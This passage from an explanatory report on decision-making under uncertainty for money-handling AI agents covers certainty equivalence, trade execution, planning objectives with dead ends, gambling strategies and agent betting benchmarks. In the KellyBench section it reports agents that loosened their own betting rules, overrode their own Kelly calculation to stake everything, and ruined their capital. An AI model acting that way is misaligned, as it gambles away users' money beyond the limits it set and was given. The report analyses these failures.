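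The agent isn't at a dead end in any of these cases, but the cost of the repair determines whether the trade was worth starting. If the agent gains *g* when both orders fill and loses *l* when one doesn't, the trade is profitable on average only if the chance of success is above l/(g + l). With a $30 profit, that threshold is 25% for a $10 loss and 75% for a $90 loss. An agent that plans for the most likely outcome uses 50% for both. It would start a trade with a 60% chance of success and a possible $90 loss, which loses $18 on average, and pass up one with a 40% chance and a possible $10 loss, which gains $6 on average.

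An agent that plans for the most likely outcome also has no reason to care which order goes first. Suppose the NO order fills 60% of the time and the YES order 95% of the time, independently. An agent that buys YES first ends up with only YES tokens 38% of the time. If it buys NO first, and buys YES only once it has the NO tokens, it ends up with only NO tokens 3% of the time.

When firms compete for the same trades, repairing incomplete ones can cost more than the trades earn. Kozhan and Tham's *How riskless is "riskless" arbitrage?* used two years of orders from a currency trading platform to simulate firms competing for the same three-part trades, such as exchanging pounds for dollars, dollars for euros and euros back into pounds at a profit. A firm that missed one part completed it at the next best price or reversed the other parts, whichever lost less. On average, each firm made about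 £2 million when two competed, but lost about £1.8 million when four competed and about £32 million when sixteen did.

A rough calculation suggests why four firms are already too many. About three units were typically available at the best price, so if four firms want one unit each, each firm has about a 75% chance of getting it. Any one of a firm's three orders will probably fill, but the chance that all three fill is only 0.75³, or 42%. A planner that assumes the most likely result for each order separately will expect all three to fill, when they probably won't.

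The chance of completing such trades has also fallen over time. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2020) found in *Execution Risk and Arbitrage Opportunities in the Foreign Exchange Markets* that these opportunities were profitable before the mid-2000s, even allowing for incomplete trades. The opportunities became rarer, and the trades harder to complete, once many computers could connect directly to the platform they studied.

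Even a complete set of tokens may tie up money for months. On the prediction market Polymarket, a trader who buys YES on every candidate in an election for less than $1 in total must normally wait for the result. Some sets of NO tokens release money sooner. With three candidates, Polymarket will immediately exchange NO on A plus NO on B for $1 plus YES on C, which always pays the same. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, estimate that traders made $1.12 million from mispriced sets, about 97% of it through this exchange. The estimate counts only complete sets, so it leaves out losses by traders who bought some of the tokens and couldn't get the rest.

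Tests of trading agents often leave out the problem too. Xia and colleagues reviewed 80 systems and found a description of how orders would be carried out for only 47. A test that assumes every order fills at the quoted price builds in planning for the most likely outcome.

### Planning on the average

A planner that replaced each uncertain result with its average would get all three small bets right. It would run just as quickly, because it would still need only one number for each action. Economists have known since the 1950s that for one class of problems this shortcut works as well as considering every possible outcome, however uncertain the future is.

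Herbert Simon published the result, called *certainty equivalence*, in 1956. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957) extended the argument about the first step of a long plan. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* lists the conditions for the result to hold. The payoff must be quadratic, which typically means the penalty grows with the square of the distance from a target. The next state must be a linear function of the current state, the action and outside random influences. The agent's actions must not affect those influences.

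The agent can then forecast each unknown quantity as its mean, given what it knows now, and solve the problem as if those forecasts were certain. It takes the first action, then replans in the same way when new information arrives. Under these conditions, no method that weighs every possible future can do better.

The proof for a single decision takes one line. If the agent chooses *a*, the unknown quantity is *W* with mean *m*, and the penalty is the squared difference, then

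E[(a − W)²] = (a − m)² + Var(W).

The last term, the variance of *W*, doesn't depend on *a*, so uncertainty makes the result worse but doesn't change the best choice. QuantEcon checks this with a small model in which an agent keeps pushing a randomly drifting quantity back towards zero. The best push is about 0.52 times the current deviation whether the noise is zero or very large, while the expected cost rises with the square of the noise.

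The theorem is about the mean, and it doesn't support planning around the most likely value, which statisticians call the *mode*. The two are equal for a symmetric bell curve, so the difference is easy to overlook. In the second bet above, the mode is a gain of $1 and the mean is a loss of 51 cents.

The right single value to plan around also depends on the penalty for being wrong. Suppose an agent must set aside euros for a bill that has a 90% chance of being €1,000 and a 10% chance of being €2,000. The most likely amount (the mode) is €1,000, and the mean is €1,100.

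- If the penalty is the square of the gap between the money and the bill, €1,100 is best. Its average penalty is 90,000, compared with 100,000 for €1,000.
- If the penalty is just the size of the gap, €1,000 is best, with an average gap of €100 instead of €180.
- If a shortfall means a missed payment and a lost supplier, the agent should probably set aside €2,000, which is neither the mean nor the mode.

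The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) give an example where planning on the mean can do much worse than planning on the mode. An unknown quantity is −1 with probability 99% and 99 with probability 1%, so its mean is 0. The agent must choose −1 or +1, and its loss is the distance between its choice and the quantity. Planning on the mean leaves the two choices tied, because both are 1 away from 0. Planning on the mode picks −1, which has an average loss of 1, compared with 2.96 for +1. The notes also prove that when the loss is a distance of this kind, the average loss from planning on the mean is never more than three times the lowest possible.

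Malinvaud (1969), in *First Order Certainty Equivalence*, proved an approximate version of the theorem for payoffs that are smooth but not quadratic. Roughly, a little uncertainty changes the best decision very little. But many trading problems aren't smooth. An order fills or it doesn't, and an exchange closes a position at one price but leaves it open if the price is a cent higher. The average of "filled" and "not filled" is a half-filled order, which may be impossible.

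Researchers have found a related rule for agents trained on learned models of the world. According to *Planning with Expectation Models* (2019), such an agent loses nothing by predicting only the average next state if it values each state as a linear function of the state's features. Those features can be anything, including a marker that equals 1 if the exchange has closed the position and 0 otherwise. The average of that marker is the probability of closure, so an agent that plans on this average already accounts for the unlikely outcome.

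### Selling a large holding

Selling a large block of shares is the best-known trading problem in which a fixed plan is optimal. *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) models a trader who must sell the whole block by a deadline. The trader can sell fast and push the price down, or sell slowly and leave more shares exposed to changes in the market price.

In their model the price follows a random walk. Each change is independent of the ones before, and the average change is zero apart from the effect of the trader's own sales. The trader minimises

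E + λV,

where E is the expected cost of selling, V is the variance of that cost, and λ measures how much the trader dislikes risk. If the price concession is proportional to the speed of selling, the number of shares the trader should still hold at time *t* is approximately

X × sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT), with κ = √(λσ²/η).

X is the initial holding, T the deadline, σ the volatility of the price and η the strength of the price concession. The hyperbolic sine, sinh, makes the holding shrink fast at first and then more slowly. A higher κ makes the trader sell faster at the start. If the trader does not dislike risk, κ is zero and the trader sells at a constant rate.

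In an invented example, a trader has 80,000 shares to sell in three days. Every 10,000 shares sold in a day lower that day's average price by one cent, daily price changes have a standard deviation of $1, and λ is one millionth. The best schedule is to sell 50,000 shares on the first day, 20,000 on the second and 10,000 on the third.

| Schedule | Expected cost (E) | Standard deviation of cost | E + λV |
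|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts each day | $2,133 | $59,600 | 5,689 |
| 50,000, then 20,000, then 10,000 | $3,000 | $31,600 | 4,000 |
| Everything on the first day | $6,400 | $0 | 6,400 |

Suppose the price falls by $2 on the first day and the trader recalculates with 30,000 shares and two days left. The new plan is still to sell 20,000 and then 10,000, and it would be the same if the price had risen. This is because past price changes don't help predict future ones, and the trader can't undo a gain or loss already made. Almgren and Chriss prove that this holds in general in their model, so the trader can write down the whole schedule before starting.

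This result supports fixed plans, but not ignoring chance when making them. The most likely price change and the average price change are both zero, so a planner that used either as its forecast would count only the cost of pushing the price down and would sell equal amounts each day. By the trader's own measure, that schedule is 42% worse than the best one. Simon and Theil's theorem doesn't justify using such a forecast, because the cost of a price change here depends on how many shares the agent has chosen to keep. The planner is right only if the user doesn't mind risk at all, or if the costs it minimises already include a penalty for variance.

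The fixed schedule also depends on prices following a random walk. If price changes tend to continue or reverse, the trader can gain by reacting to them, though Almgren and Chriss calculate that the gain is small and doesn't grow with the size of the holding. A scheduled announcement matters more. The best plan then has one schedule up to the announcement and a different one for each possible result, and even the first schedule generally differs from the one the trader would follow without the news. For unexpected events, Almgren and Chriss advise watching the market and changing the schedule quickly.

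Robert Almgren later questioned the result himself. In *Adaptive Arrival Price*, Almgren and Lorenz (2006) use two bets to explain why. Bet A pays 0 or 6 with equal probability, and bet B always pays 1. An investor values a gamble at its mean minus one ninth of its variance, so A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. Playing A twice is worth 4. The investor can also decide in advance to play A, then switch to B after a win or play A again after a loss. The four equally likely totals are 0, 6, 7 and 7, so this plan is worth 4.06.

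For a sale, the equivalent is to speed up after the price has moved in the trader's favour and slow down after it has moved against. This lowers the variance of the whole order, measured from the start. A trader who reconsidered halfway would see no reason to follow the rule, since the early gain would already have been made. Whether the fixed schedule is best therefore depends on whether the user judges the whole order or only what remains of it. *Mean–Variance Optimal Adaptive Execution* (Lorenz and Almgren, 2011) reports substantial improvements from reacting to prices, especially for large positions. However, the 2006 paper warns that the method could lose much more than it gains if prices have momentum.

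Hedging an option is a clearer case against a fixed list of trades. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a set price. Someone who has sold one can offset the risk by holding a certain number of shares, but the right number changes whenever the share price does. The trader can work out in advance how that number depends on the price, but can't know which trades will be needed. Almgren and Lorenz call a fixed list dramatically suboptimal for this task.

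### Buying $1,000 of an index fund

Most users are more likely to ask an agent to put $1,000 of spare cash into a large index fund, with no borrowing, than to sell 80,000 shares. Suppose each share costs $100, the gap between the buying and selling prices is two cents, and the fund's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%.

The simple plan is to place one order and expect it to fill at about $100. Almgren and Chriss suggest estimating the fixed cost of trading as half the bid-ask spread plus fees. For these ten shares, that is ten cents plus any fee. An order this small has practically no effect on the price, so there is no reason to split it up over time. Almgren and Lorenz show that reacting to prices stops being useful as the order gets small.

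The unlikely outcomes all cost the user little. If the price moves during a one-minute delay, the typical change is about 50 cents on the whole purchase, and it is about as likely to help as to hurt. If only six shares fill, the agent orders the other four. If the exchange closes first, the agent buys the next day. The total price may have moved by about $10 in either direction by then, but a fund that grows by 7% a year gains only about 28 cents on $1,000 in an average trading day. A 5% chance of this delay therefore costs a little over one cent on average, which is the most a planner could save the user by taking it into account.

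The same is true if the agent must first sell $1,000 of another fund to pay for the purchase. The sale may go through on a day when the purchase doesn't, leaving the user with cash overnight. The agent can then replan and buy the next morning, which costs the user an average of about 28 cents in missed growth.

All this applies to carrying out the order. If the agent also decides how much of the user's savings to put into the fund, it is choosing a stake and must account for the small chance that the fund loses half its value.

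## How should the chance of success be weighed against cost?

An agent often has to choose between a cheap plan that may fail and a more expensive one that fails less often. It needs an *objective*, a rule for ranking policies that differ in both cost and probability of reaching the goal. Planning researchers have proposed several, and two reasonable ones can lead to opposite actions for the same payment or bet.

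### Why expected cost breaks down

The usual objective is to reach the goal at the lowest expected cost. In the standard model, an agent incurs a cost for each action until it reaches the goal, so its total cost is infinite if it gets stuck in a dead end. This objective gives the right answer in *climber*. The unaided climb has a 40% chance of an infinite cost, so its expected cost is infinite, while calling for help and going down the ladder costs 2.

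Now suppose there is nobody in the street. The climber can go down a drainpipe, which kills 1% of those who try it, or down the bare wall, which kills 40%. Both routes have infinite expected cost, because 1% of infinity is as large as 40% of it, so the planner has no reason to prefer the drainpipe. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) point out that expected cost stops being useful in this way when no policy is certain to reach the goal.

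Counting cost only until the agent fails can make a dangerous climb appear to have a lower cost than calling for help, because a climber who dies after one action has a cost of only 1.

Agents that handle money will usually face this problem, because no check catches every wrong account number and a spending limit creates more dead ends. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, model such a limit by making the remaining budget part of the state. An agent that runs out of budget before it reaches the goal has failed, even if it needed only one more dollar.

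### Objectives for problems with dead ends

Let P(π) be the goal probability of a policy π, and C(π) its expected spending up to the point where it succeeds or fails. The simplest repair ignores cost altogether:

maximise P(π).

Steinmetz and colleagues call this MaxProb. They also study a weaker version, AtLeastProb, where the task is only to decide whether some policy reaches the goal with at least a given probability.

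An agent that follows MaxProb may waste money whenever the waste doesn't lower its chance of success. A common refinement is to pick the cheapest of the safest policies:

minimise C(π) subject to P(π) = P*,

where P* is the highest goal probability that any policy can achieve. Researchers disagree about which costs to include. Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, averages the cost only over histories that reach the goal. Trevizan and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, also count what the agent spends before it fails. Their version suits payments better, since a fee is gone whether or not the money arrives.

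Another repair is to charge a fixed penalty D for failure:

minimise C(π) + D × (1 − P(π)).

Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone with an expensive concert ticket who must fly to another city on the day of the show. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A scheduled flight with a connection is much cheaper but might arrive late. Missing the concert would lose only the price of the ticket, so the scheduled flight is the sensible choice. They argue that no finite penalty is appropriate for a group climbing Mount Everest, where failure can mean death, so the climbers should maximise their chance of success first and consider cost second.

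The last repair lets the user set α, the highest acceptable chance of failure:

minimise C(π) subject to 1 − P(π) ≤ α.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem has a threshold above which a penalty gives the same policies as putting safety first. They know of no principled way to find this threshold, though they consider it easy to guess in practice. In their experiments on competition problems, a penalty of 500 was always enough, and using a penalty was at least ten times faster than putting safety first. However, Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that no single penalty is large enough for every problem.

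### The price of preventing one failure

An invented example shows the effect of the penalty. A factory can give a job to a human or a robot, and the expected cost is 475 + 0.05D with the human and 90 + 0.1D with the robot. The human costs 385 more but fails half as often, 5% of the time instead of 10%. The two are equal when

D = (475 − 90) / (0.1 − 0.05) = 7,700.

Below that penalty the factory should use the robot, and above it the human. An agent that maximises goal probability always uses the human.

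The same division works for any two options. Dividing the extra cost of the safer option by the reduction in the chance of failure gives the cost of preventing one failure. If a failure would cost less than that, the safer option is not worth the extra cost.

In the hypothetical $10,000 payment, a $15 check lowers the chance of paying the wrong account from 1% to 0.05%. Suppose the agent can also use an escrow service that charges $200 and fails 0.01% of the time, and that the payer's account doesn't hold enough to pay twice.

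| Way to pay | Fee | Chance of failure | Expected cost if a failure costs $8,000 | Expected cost if a failure costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | $0 | 1% | $80 | $10,000 |
| With the check | $15 | 0.05% | $19 | $515 |
| Through escrow | $200 | 0.01% | $200.80 | $300 |

The check is clearly the best option when the expected loss from a failure is $8,000. Compared with paying unchecked, it costs $15 / 0.0095, or about $1,579, for each failure it prevents. Escrow costs $185 more than the check and lowers the chance of failure by another 0.04 percentage points, so the agent would have to send 2,500 payments through escrow, at a total extra cost of $462,500, to prevent one more $8,000 loss.

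An agent that maximises goal probability chooses escrow anyway. It would do so even if the fee were $5,000, or if the payment were only $20. Breaking ties by cost doesn't help, because escrow is the only policy with the highest goal probability.

Freire and Delgado prove that this waste has no limit. An agent that puts goal probability first may accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small gain in safety. In their example, a person wants to cross a river that flows towards a waterfall. Swimming from further upstream is safer, but only the bridge, 10,000 metres away, is completely safe. Such an agent always walks to the bridge, even if swimming from half that distance would be almost as safe.

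A firm spending limit prevents the worst of this. If the user allows at most $100 in fees, escrow is unavailable and the agent buys the check. Freire and Delgado propose a subtler repair, which gives each history a score of

u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and u(C) if it doesn't.

Here u is a bounded function that falls as the cost C rises, and K is a bonus for success. If K is larger than the range of u, any success scores higher than any failure. But the agent compares policies by their average score, so it can accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for a large saving. With K equal to the range of u, for example, a policy that is certain to succeed can score lower than another only if the other succeeds at least half the time. The drawback is that K is not in dollars, and few users could say what value of K reflects their preferences.

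A penalty in dollars is easier to understand, but it can make an agent give up too early. In Kolobov and colleagues' version, the agent pays the penalty D and stops once the expected cost of continuing reaches D. The planner treats such a state like a dead end, even if the agent could still reach the goal.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the penalty stands for. Suppose the agent has sent the money to a stranger, and a lawyer offers to pursue the remaining $8,000 for $900, with a 10% chance of recovering it all. Continuing has an expected cost of $900 + 0.9 × $8,000 = $8,100, which is more than the $8,000 penalty for giving up, so the agent gives up. If only money is at stake, that is the right decision, because the $900 fee would recover only $800 on average. It may be wrong if the user chose $8,000 as a rough value for something else, such as keeping a promise to the supplier.

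### Caps on the chance of failure

A penalty that is too low can make failure attractive. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, give an example with two routes. The safe route always reaches the goal and costs 20. The risky one reaches it 40% of the time at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails after a cost of 5. With a penalty of 10, the expected cost of the risky route is

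0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19,

so the planner chooses it, although it fails more often and costs more when it succeeds. The low average comes from the failures, which happen early and are therefore cheap.

If failing really costs the user only 10, this is the right choice. But Roche and colleagues have in mind cases like a drone that crashes on its way to a fire. Crashing early is no better than crashing late, because the drone puts out none of the fire either way. They propose that the user set a minimum chance of success and the planner minimise the average cost of the successful attempts only.

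In their experiments, adding a minimum chance of success to an ordinary penalty gave the user little control over the success rate. On one version of triangle tireworld, a planner with a penalty of 50 reached the goal about 94% of the time even when the user required only 15%, and with a penalty of 100 it always did. Their own method stayed close to the required rate. Across 16 test problems, it reduced the average cost of successful trips by 10% to 50% compared with the safest policy.

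This objective suits drones better than payments. When money goes to the wrong account, the attempt has failed, so the average excludes the loss. If the user accepts a 1% chance of failure, the agent never buys the $15 check, even for a $10 million payment, because unchecked payments that arrive have no fee.

Leaving failed attempts out of the average cost can also reward an agent for failing. Roche and colleagues prove that the best policy may depend on how much the agent has already spent, and their formulas imply this incentive. Suppose successful attempts cost $50 on average and the agent has already spent $300 on the current one. Completing it would raise the average, but a failed attempt isn't counted, so the agent scores better by failing as long as it still meets the required success rate.

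An ordinary cap avoids both problems if the cost includes losses. If the expected loss is $8,000, a cap of 1% lets the agent buy the check, and it does. A cap of 0.02% forces it to use escrow. The user should know that the tighter cap costs about $182 more per payment.

If the agent minimises only fees, the cheapest way to meet a cap on failures may be to choose at random which payments to check. To keep the failure rate at 0.5%, it can check about 53% of payments and send the rest unchecked, for an average fee of just under $8. Roche and colleagues show that mixing at most two policies is likewise enough for their objective, if costs are whole numbers and the budget is limited. A firm with thousands of similar invoices might accept random checks, but a user with one large invoice probably wouldn't want the agent to decide at random whether to check it.

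### Staking everything in a losing game

An agent that maximises its chance of reaching its goal is too careful with escrow, but this objective can also make it reckless. Suppose the agent has $50, needs $100, and can make even-money bets with a 40% chance of winning. If it stakes all $50 at once, it has a 40% chance of reaching its goal.

Staking $1 at a time seems more prudent. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, derives the chance of reaching the target with a constant stake:

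((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1).

Here p is the chance of winning a bet, q is 1 − p, and x and a are the starting capital and the target, both measured in stakes. For $1 stakes, x is 50, a is 100 and q/p is 1.5, so the formula simplifies to 1 / (1.5⁵⁰ + 1), or about 1.6 in a billion.

| Constant stake | Chance of reaching $100 | Average number of bets | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.6 in a billion | 250 | $50 |
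| $5 | 1.7% | 48 | $48 |
| $10 | 11.6% | 19 | $38 |
| $25 | 30.8% | 3.8 | $19 |
| $50 | 40% | 1 | $10 |

Each dollar staked loses 20 cents on average, so the agent loses least by staking as few dollars in total as possible. If it makes small bets, it avoids a sudden loss but stakes about $250 in total, for an average loss of about $50, which is all the money it has.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this problem in a 1965 book on gambling. In the best-known strategy, which they called *bold play*, the player stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. A bold player with $75 first stakes $25. If that bet loses, the player stakes the remaining $50, so the chance of success is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 64%. Dubins and Savage proved that when the odds are against the player, no strategy has a higher chance of reaching the target.

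*Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that bold play may no longer be best if the casino limits each stake, though it still is when the limit is exactly the target divided by a whole number. Not knowing the odds matters less than a stake limit, because Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found strategies that come close to the best possible chance of reaching the target, whatever the probability of winning each bet.

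Shepp (2009) describes the gambler as owing money to the mafia, who will kill him unless he repays it in full. He would be killed whether he had $99 or nothing, so he has no reason to hold any money back.

An agent that takes "turn this $50 into $100" as its only goal values $99 no more than zero, though few users would. Most users would rather keep their $50 than accept a 60% chance of losing it, so the agent should not bet any of their money. An agent that maximised expected money or expected log wealth would also refuse the bet.

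Ambitious targets make this worse. Lobstar Wilde's instructions were to turn $50,000 into $1 million. With fair bets, no strategy could succeed more than 5% of the time. With even-money bets that win 40% of the time, bold play would succeed about 1.7% of the time and otherwise lose everything, but an agent that cared only about the target would still play.

When the odds are favourable, the agent should make small bets instead. If it wins 60% of its bets, staking $1 at a time turns $50 into $100 almost every time, though it takes about 250 bets. Staking everything succeeds only 60% of the time. A planner that treats every outcome as a separate action stakes everything in both games, because a single win is the shortest path to $100. This happens to be the best strategy in the losing game, but in the favourable game it carries a 40% risk of ruin that $1 bets would almost entirely avoid.

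### Pricing a lost payment and pricing ruin

Whether an agent can safely ignore unlikely outcomes depends on its objective as well as its task. Suppose the supplier's invoice is for $1,000 instead of $10,000, the agent can afford to pay it only once, and the error and recovery rates are the same. The expected cost is $8 without the check and $15.40 with it. An agent that assumes the payment will arrive skips the check, which is the right choice if the user wants the lowest expected cost but a mistake if the user wants the best chance of paying the supplier, because the check would raise that chance.

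Whether an agent can plan around the most likely outcome of the losing bet also depends on the user's objective. An agent that plans this way expects to lose, so it refuses to play. Refusing is correct for a user who wants as much money as possible on average, but it gives up a 40% chance of success for a user who must have $100 by tonight.

The agent can usually estimate how much a failed payment would cost. It can add up the money it doesn't expect to get back, late fees, interest and any business the user may lose. The estimate can be rough. In the $10,000 example, the check is the best choice for any loss between about $1,579 and $462,500. If a missed payment might also damage the user's relationship with the supplier, the check is still the best choice whether that damage is worth $10,000 or $100,000.

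Ruin is often harder to price. A user who gives an agent $1,000 of spare money can lose $1,000 and little else. But if the money was for next year's rent, losing it could mean debt or eviction, and the user may be unable to name any sum that would make up for that. Maximising expected log wealth avoids having to set a price by treating the loss of everything as infinitely bad. That may be reasonable for someone's life savings, but it is excessive for a small account the user could refill next month.

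When the user can't put a dollar figure on ruin, it is easier to cap the chance of it. For example, a 5% cap reduced the trading agent's stake to 2.8% of its capital. The cap has to cover a definite period, because a 1% chance of ruin each month becomes about a 30% chance over three years. It also covers only ruin, so the agent still has to count smaller losses in dollars.

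## How do AI agents that handle money treat unlikely outcomes?

Researchers can infer whether an agent has planned for bad luck from how much it stakes and what it checks. An agent that plans around the most likely outcome ignores the chance of every other outcome, so its decisions stay the same when that chance changes. It stakes as much on a 55% chance as on a 95% chance, uses the same leverage in a calm market as in a volatile one, and checks large payments no more often than small ones. It also never bets on a draw if it gives the draw a 25% chance, however generous the odds, because one of the other two results must be more likely.

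These habits can have other causes. An agent may weigh the chances but estimate them badly. It may trade in a market where it loses on average whatever it does. Its user may have fixed the size of its trades, or it may make a sound plan and fail to carry it out. A loss is therefore weak evidence of how an agent plans, and the agent's individual decisions are usually better evidence.

### Betting on a football season

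In KellyBench, an agent starts with £220 and bets on matches in the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Before each of 120 matchdays, it sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds. It can write and run forecasting programs on thirty years of match data, and it can bet on a match's result or on whether the match will have more than 2.5 goals. Its score is the change in the logarithm of its capital, so an agent with accurate estimates does best by following the Kelly rule.

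The bookmakers' odds include a profit margin, so the probabilities they imply add up to about 105.3%, rather than the 100% of fair odds. An agent with the same information as the bookmakers therefore loses about 5% of each stake on average.

Grady and colleagues ran each of five models through the season five times. The last column of the table shows how much less accurate the agent's probabilities were than the bookmakers' on the bets it placed. The measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

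| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 0.080 |

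Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. Those six could have avoided ruin by staking a penny on each compulsory bet, which would have risked £1.20 over the whole season and left them with at least £218.80. One GPT-5.4 run bet only pennies on 60% of the matchdays, after it made about 160 tool calls to build a forecasting model and found that the bookmakers' odds were slightly more accurate.

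Bad estimates explain many of the losses better than neglect of unlikely results does. In the opening match of one Claude Opus 4.6 run, newly promoted Burnley played the champions, Manchester City. The odds on Burnley were 8.0, so a winning £1 bet would return £8, which implies a 12.5% chance of a Burnley win. The agent's forecasting model gave Burnley 40.1%. The Kelly fraction for that estimate is (7 × 0.401 − 0.599)/7, or 31.5% of capital. The agent staked a quarter of that amount, £17, on Burnley, plus £6 on a draw and £5 on a low-scoring match, and lost all three bets.

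A Burnley win was the most likely result according to the forecasting model, so an agent that planned around the most likely outcome would have staked all £220 on it and nothing on the draw, which had a 26.9% chance. The real agent instead allowed for losing and used the right formula, but with a 12.5% chance the same formula gives a stake of zero. The agent later realised that its model relied too heavily on how often home teams win. It rebuilt the model around the bookmakers' odds and recovered from £135 to £219.

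The models with the least accurate probabilities also lost the most. If we ignore the bookmaker's margin, Kelly's growth formula implies that an agent staking the full Kelly fraction loses a share of its capital on each bet roughly equal to its excess log loss. GPT-5.4 had an excess log loss of 0.016, so full Kelly staking would have lost it about 84% of its capital over its average of 115 bets. It lost only 8%, probably because it staked much less. Kimi K2.5 had an excess log loss of 0.080, at which a full Kelly bettor would lose half its capital in about nine bets.

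GPT-5.4 usually staked a fixed share of its capital, between 4% and 8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly aimed for 15% to 25% of the Kelly fraction. The other models' stakes varied from run to run, from a flat £10 to the full Kelly fraction. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule in its reasoning, but in nine of the 25 runs the model placed its bets without a principled rule, and in seven it wrote code for the Kelly rule but never ran it.

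The agents that staked a fixed share seem to have allowed for losses in general without working out how likely each one was. If they had been sure of winning, they would have staked everything instead of 5%. But staking a fixed share still ignores the odds, as planning around the most likely outcome does.

The ruined runs failed in different ways. One Gemini agent kept staking £10 as its capital shrank, though £10 is 4.5% of £220 and 20% of £50. Another placed thirteen bets on one matchday, together worth 38% of its capital. A third loosened its rules until it accepted bets with an average loss of up to 10% by its own model's estimate. One Kimi agent accidentally put £251, or 98% of its money, on a single match by sending a garbled command. Another Kimi agent overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked everything on its final bet. Of these failures, this one looks most like treating a win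 as certain, although an agent trying to recover its losses might do the same.

Replanning helped only when the agent also corrected its estimates. Runs that kept updating their models and strategies lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for runs that never did. Some of this gap may reflect the ability of the underlying AI models, since stronger AI models adapted more. One GLM-5 agent wrote three critiques of its own betting that correctly identified several errors, including giving every draw the same 25% chance, but it never corrected them.

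The bookmakers' odds were hard to beat but perhaps not impossible. A person with two years' experience with football models spent a week on the task and made 5.1% from 39 bets, but by their own estimates the bets had a 38% chance of losing money overall. When Grady and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a checklist from betting experts, its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. All these results come from the same season, so a few surprising matches could have affected many runs at once.

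### Newer models at the World Cup

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) tested successors to two of these models, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok. About a day before each of the tournament's 104 matches, each agent searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to $100 of pretend money.

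The money didn't carry over between matches, so no agent could be ruined. An agent that wanted the highest average profit would bet the full $100 whenever it thought the odds were favourable and nothing otherwise. An agent that treated the likeliest result as certain would bet $100 on it every time. The last row of the table shows a simple version of that rule, which is to always bet on the betting market's favourite.

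| Bettor | Bets | Average stake | Return on money staked | Bets against the market's favourite | Correlation of stake with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $21 | −18.1% | 58% | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $27 | +8.0% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $84 | +3.7% | 14% | 0.54 |
| Grok | 104 | $61 | +10.3% | 5% | 0.85 |
| $100 on every favourite | 104 | $100 | +10.0% | 0% | n/a |

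The simple rule, which ignores unlikely results, made $1,041, more than any of the agents. This was lucky, because the tournament had fewer upsets than the odds implied. Favourites whose price implied about a 62% chance of winning won 78% of the time. If the market's probabilities had been right, the same bets would have lost about $500 on average because of the bookmakers' margin.

All four agents picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches, and none gave more accurate probabilities overall than the market. Their returns therefore differed mostly because of which bets they placed and how much they staked.

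Grok came closest to planning around the most likely outcome. It bet on every match, backed the favourite 95% of the time and staked more when it was more confident. Ding and colleagues call this staking pattern Kelly-like, but a Kelly stake depends on the agent's advantage over the odds. If an agent and the market both give a team a 90% chance, the Kelly stake is zero. The correlation between Grok's stakes and the advantage it claimed was only 0.13. Still, Grok bet less on narrow favourites than on strong ones, which an agent that ignored the chance of losing would have no reason to do.

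Claude did almost the opposite, mentioning the odds in every forecast, betting against the favourite more often than not, and staking more when it was less confident. An agent planning around the most likely outcome would never bet this way. Claude was looking for outsiders that the market had underrated, but its probabilities were not better than the market's, as they would need to be for this approach to be sound.

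It also staked more on unlikely outcomes than on likely ones, when it should have done the opposite. Suppose an agent believes a result is five percentage points more likely than fair odds imply. The Kelly stake is 12.5% of capital if the odds imply a 60% chance, but only 6.25% if they imply 20%, because a bet on an unlikely result loses more often.

The ranking of the four agents may not last. Luck alone can easily change the return on a hundred bets like Grok's by eight percentage points in either direction, and it can change Claude's return by more because Claude made fewer bets at longer odds.

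### Leverage that ignores volatility

The largest record of agents trading over months comes from DX Research Group, a company that built and ran the systems it studied. Its paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), describes two of them.

On the first system, agents in 3,505 accounts traded twelve joke cryptocurrencies with users' real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. The median return was 0.49 times the starting amount. Each swap cost 2.3%, so an agent that swapped its whole balance thirty times would lose about half of it even if prices never moved. Because this fee is certain, the losses are little evidence of how agents treat unlikely outcomes.

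The second system is more useful for this question because its agents used leverage. They traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. Most had $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices. Users set up their agents with five sliders, for settings such as risk and trading frequency, and could add written instructions.
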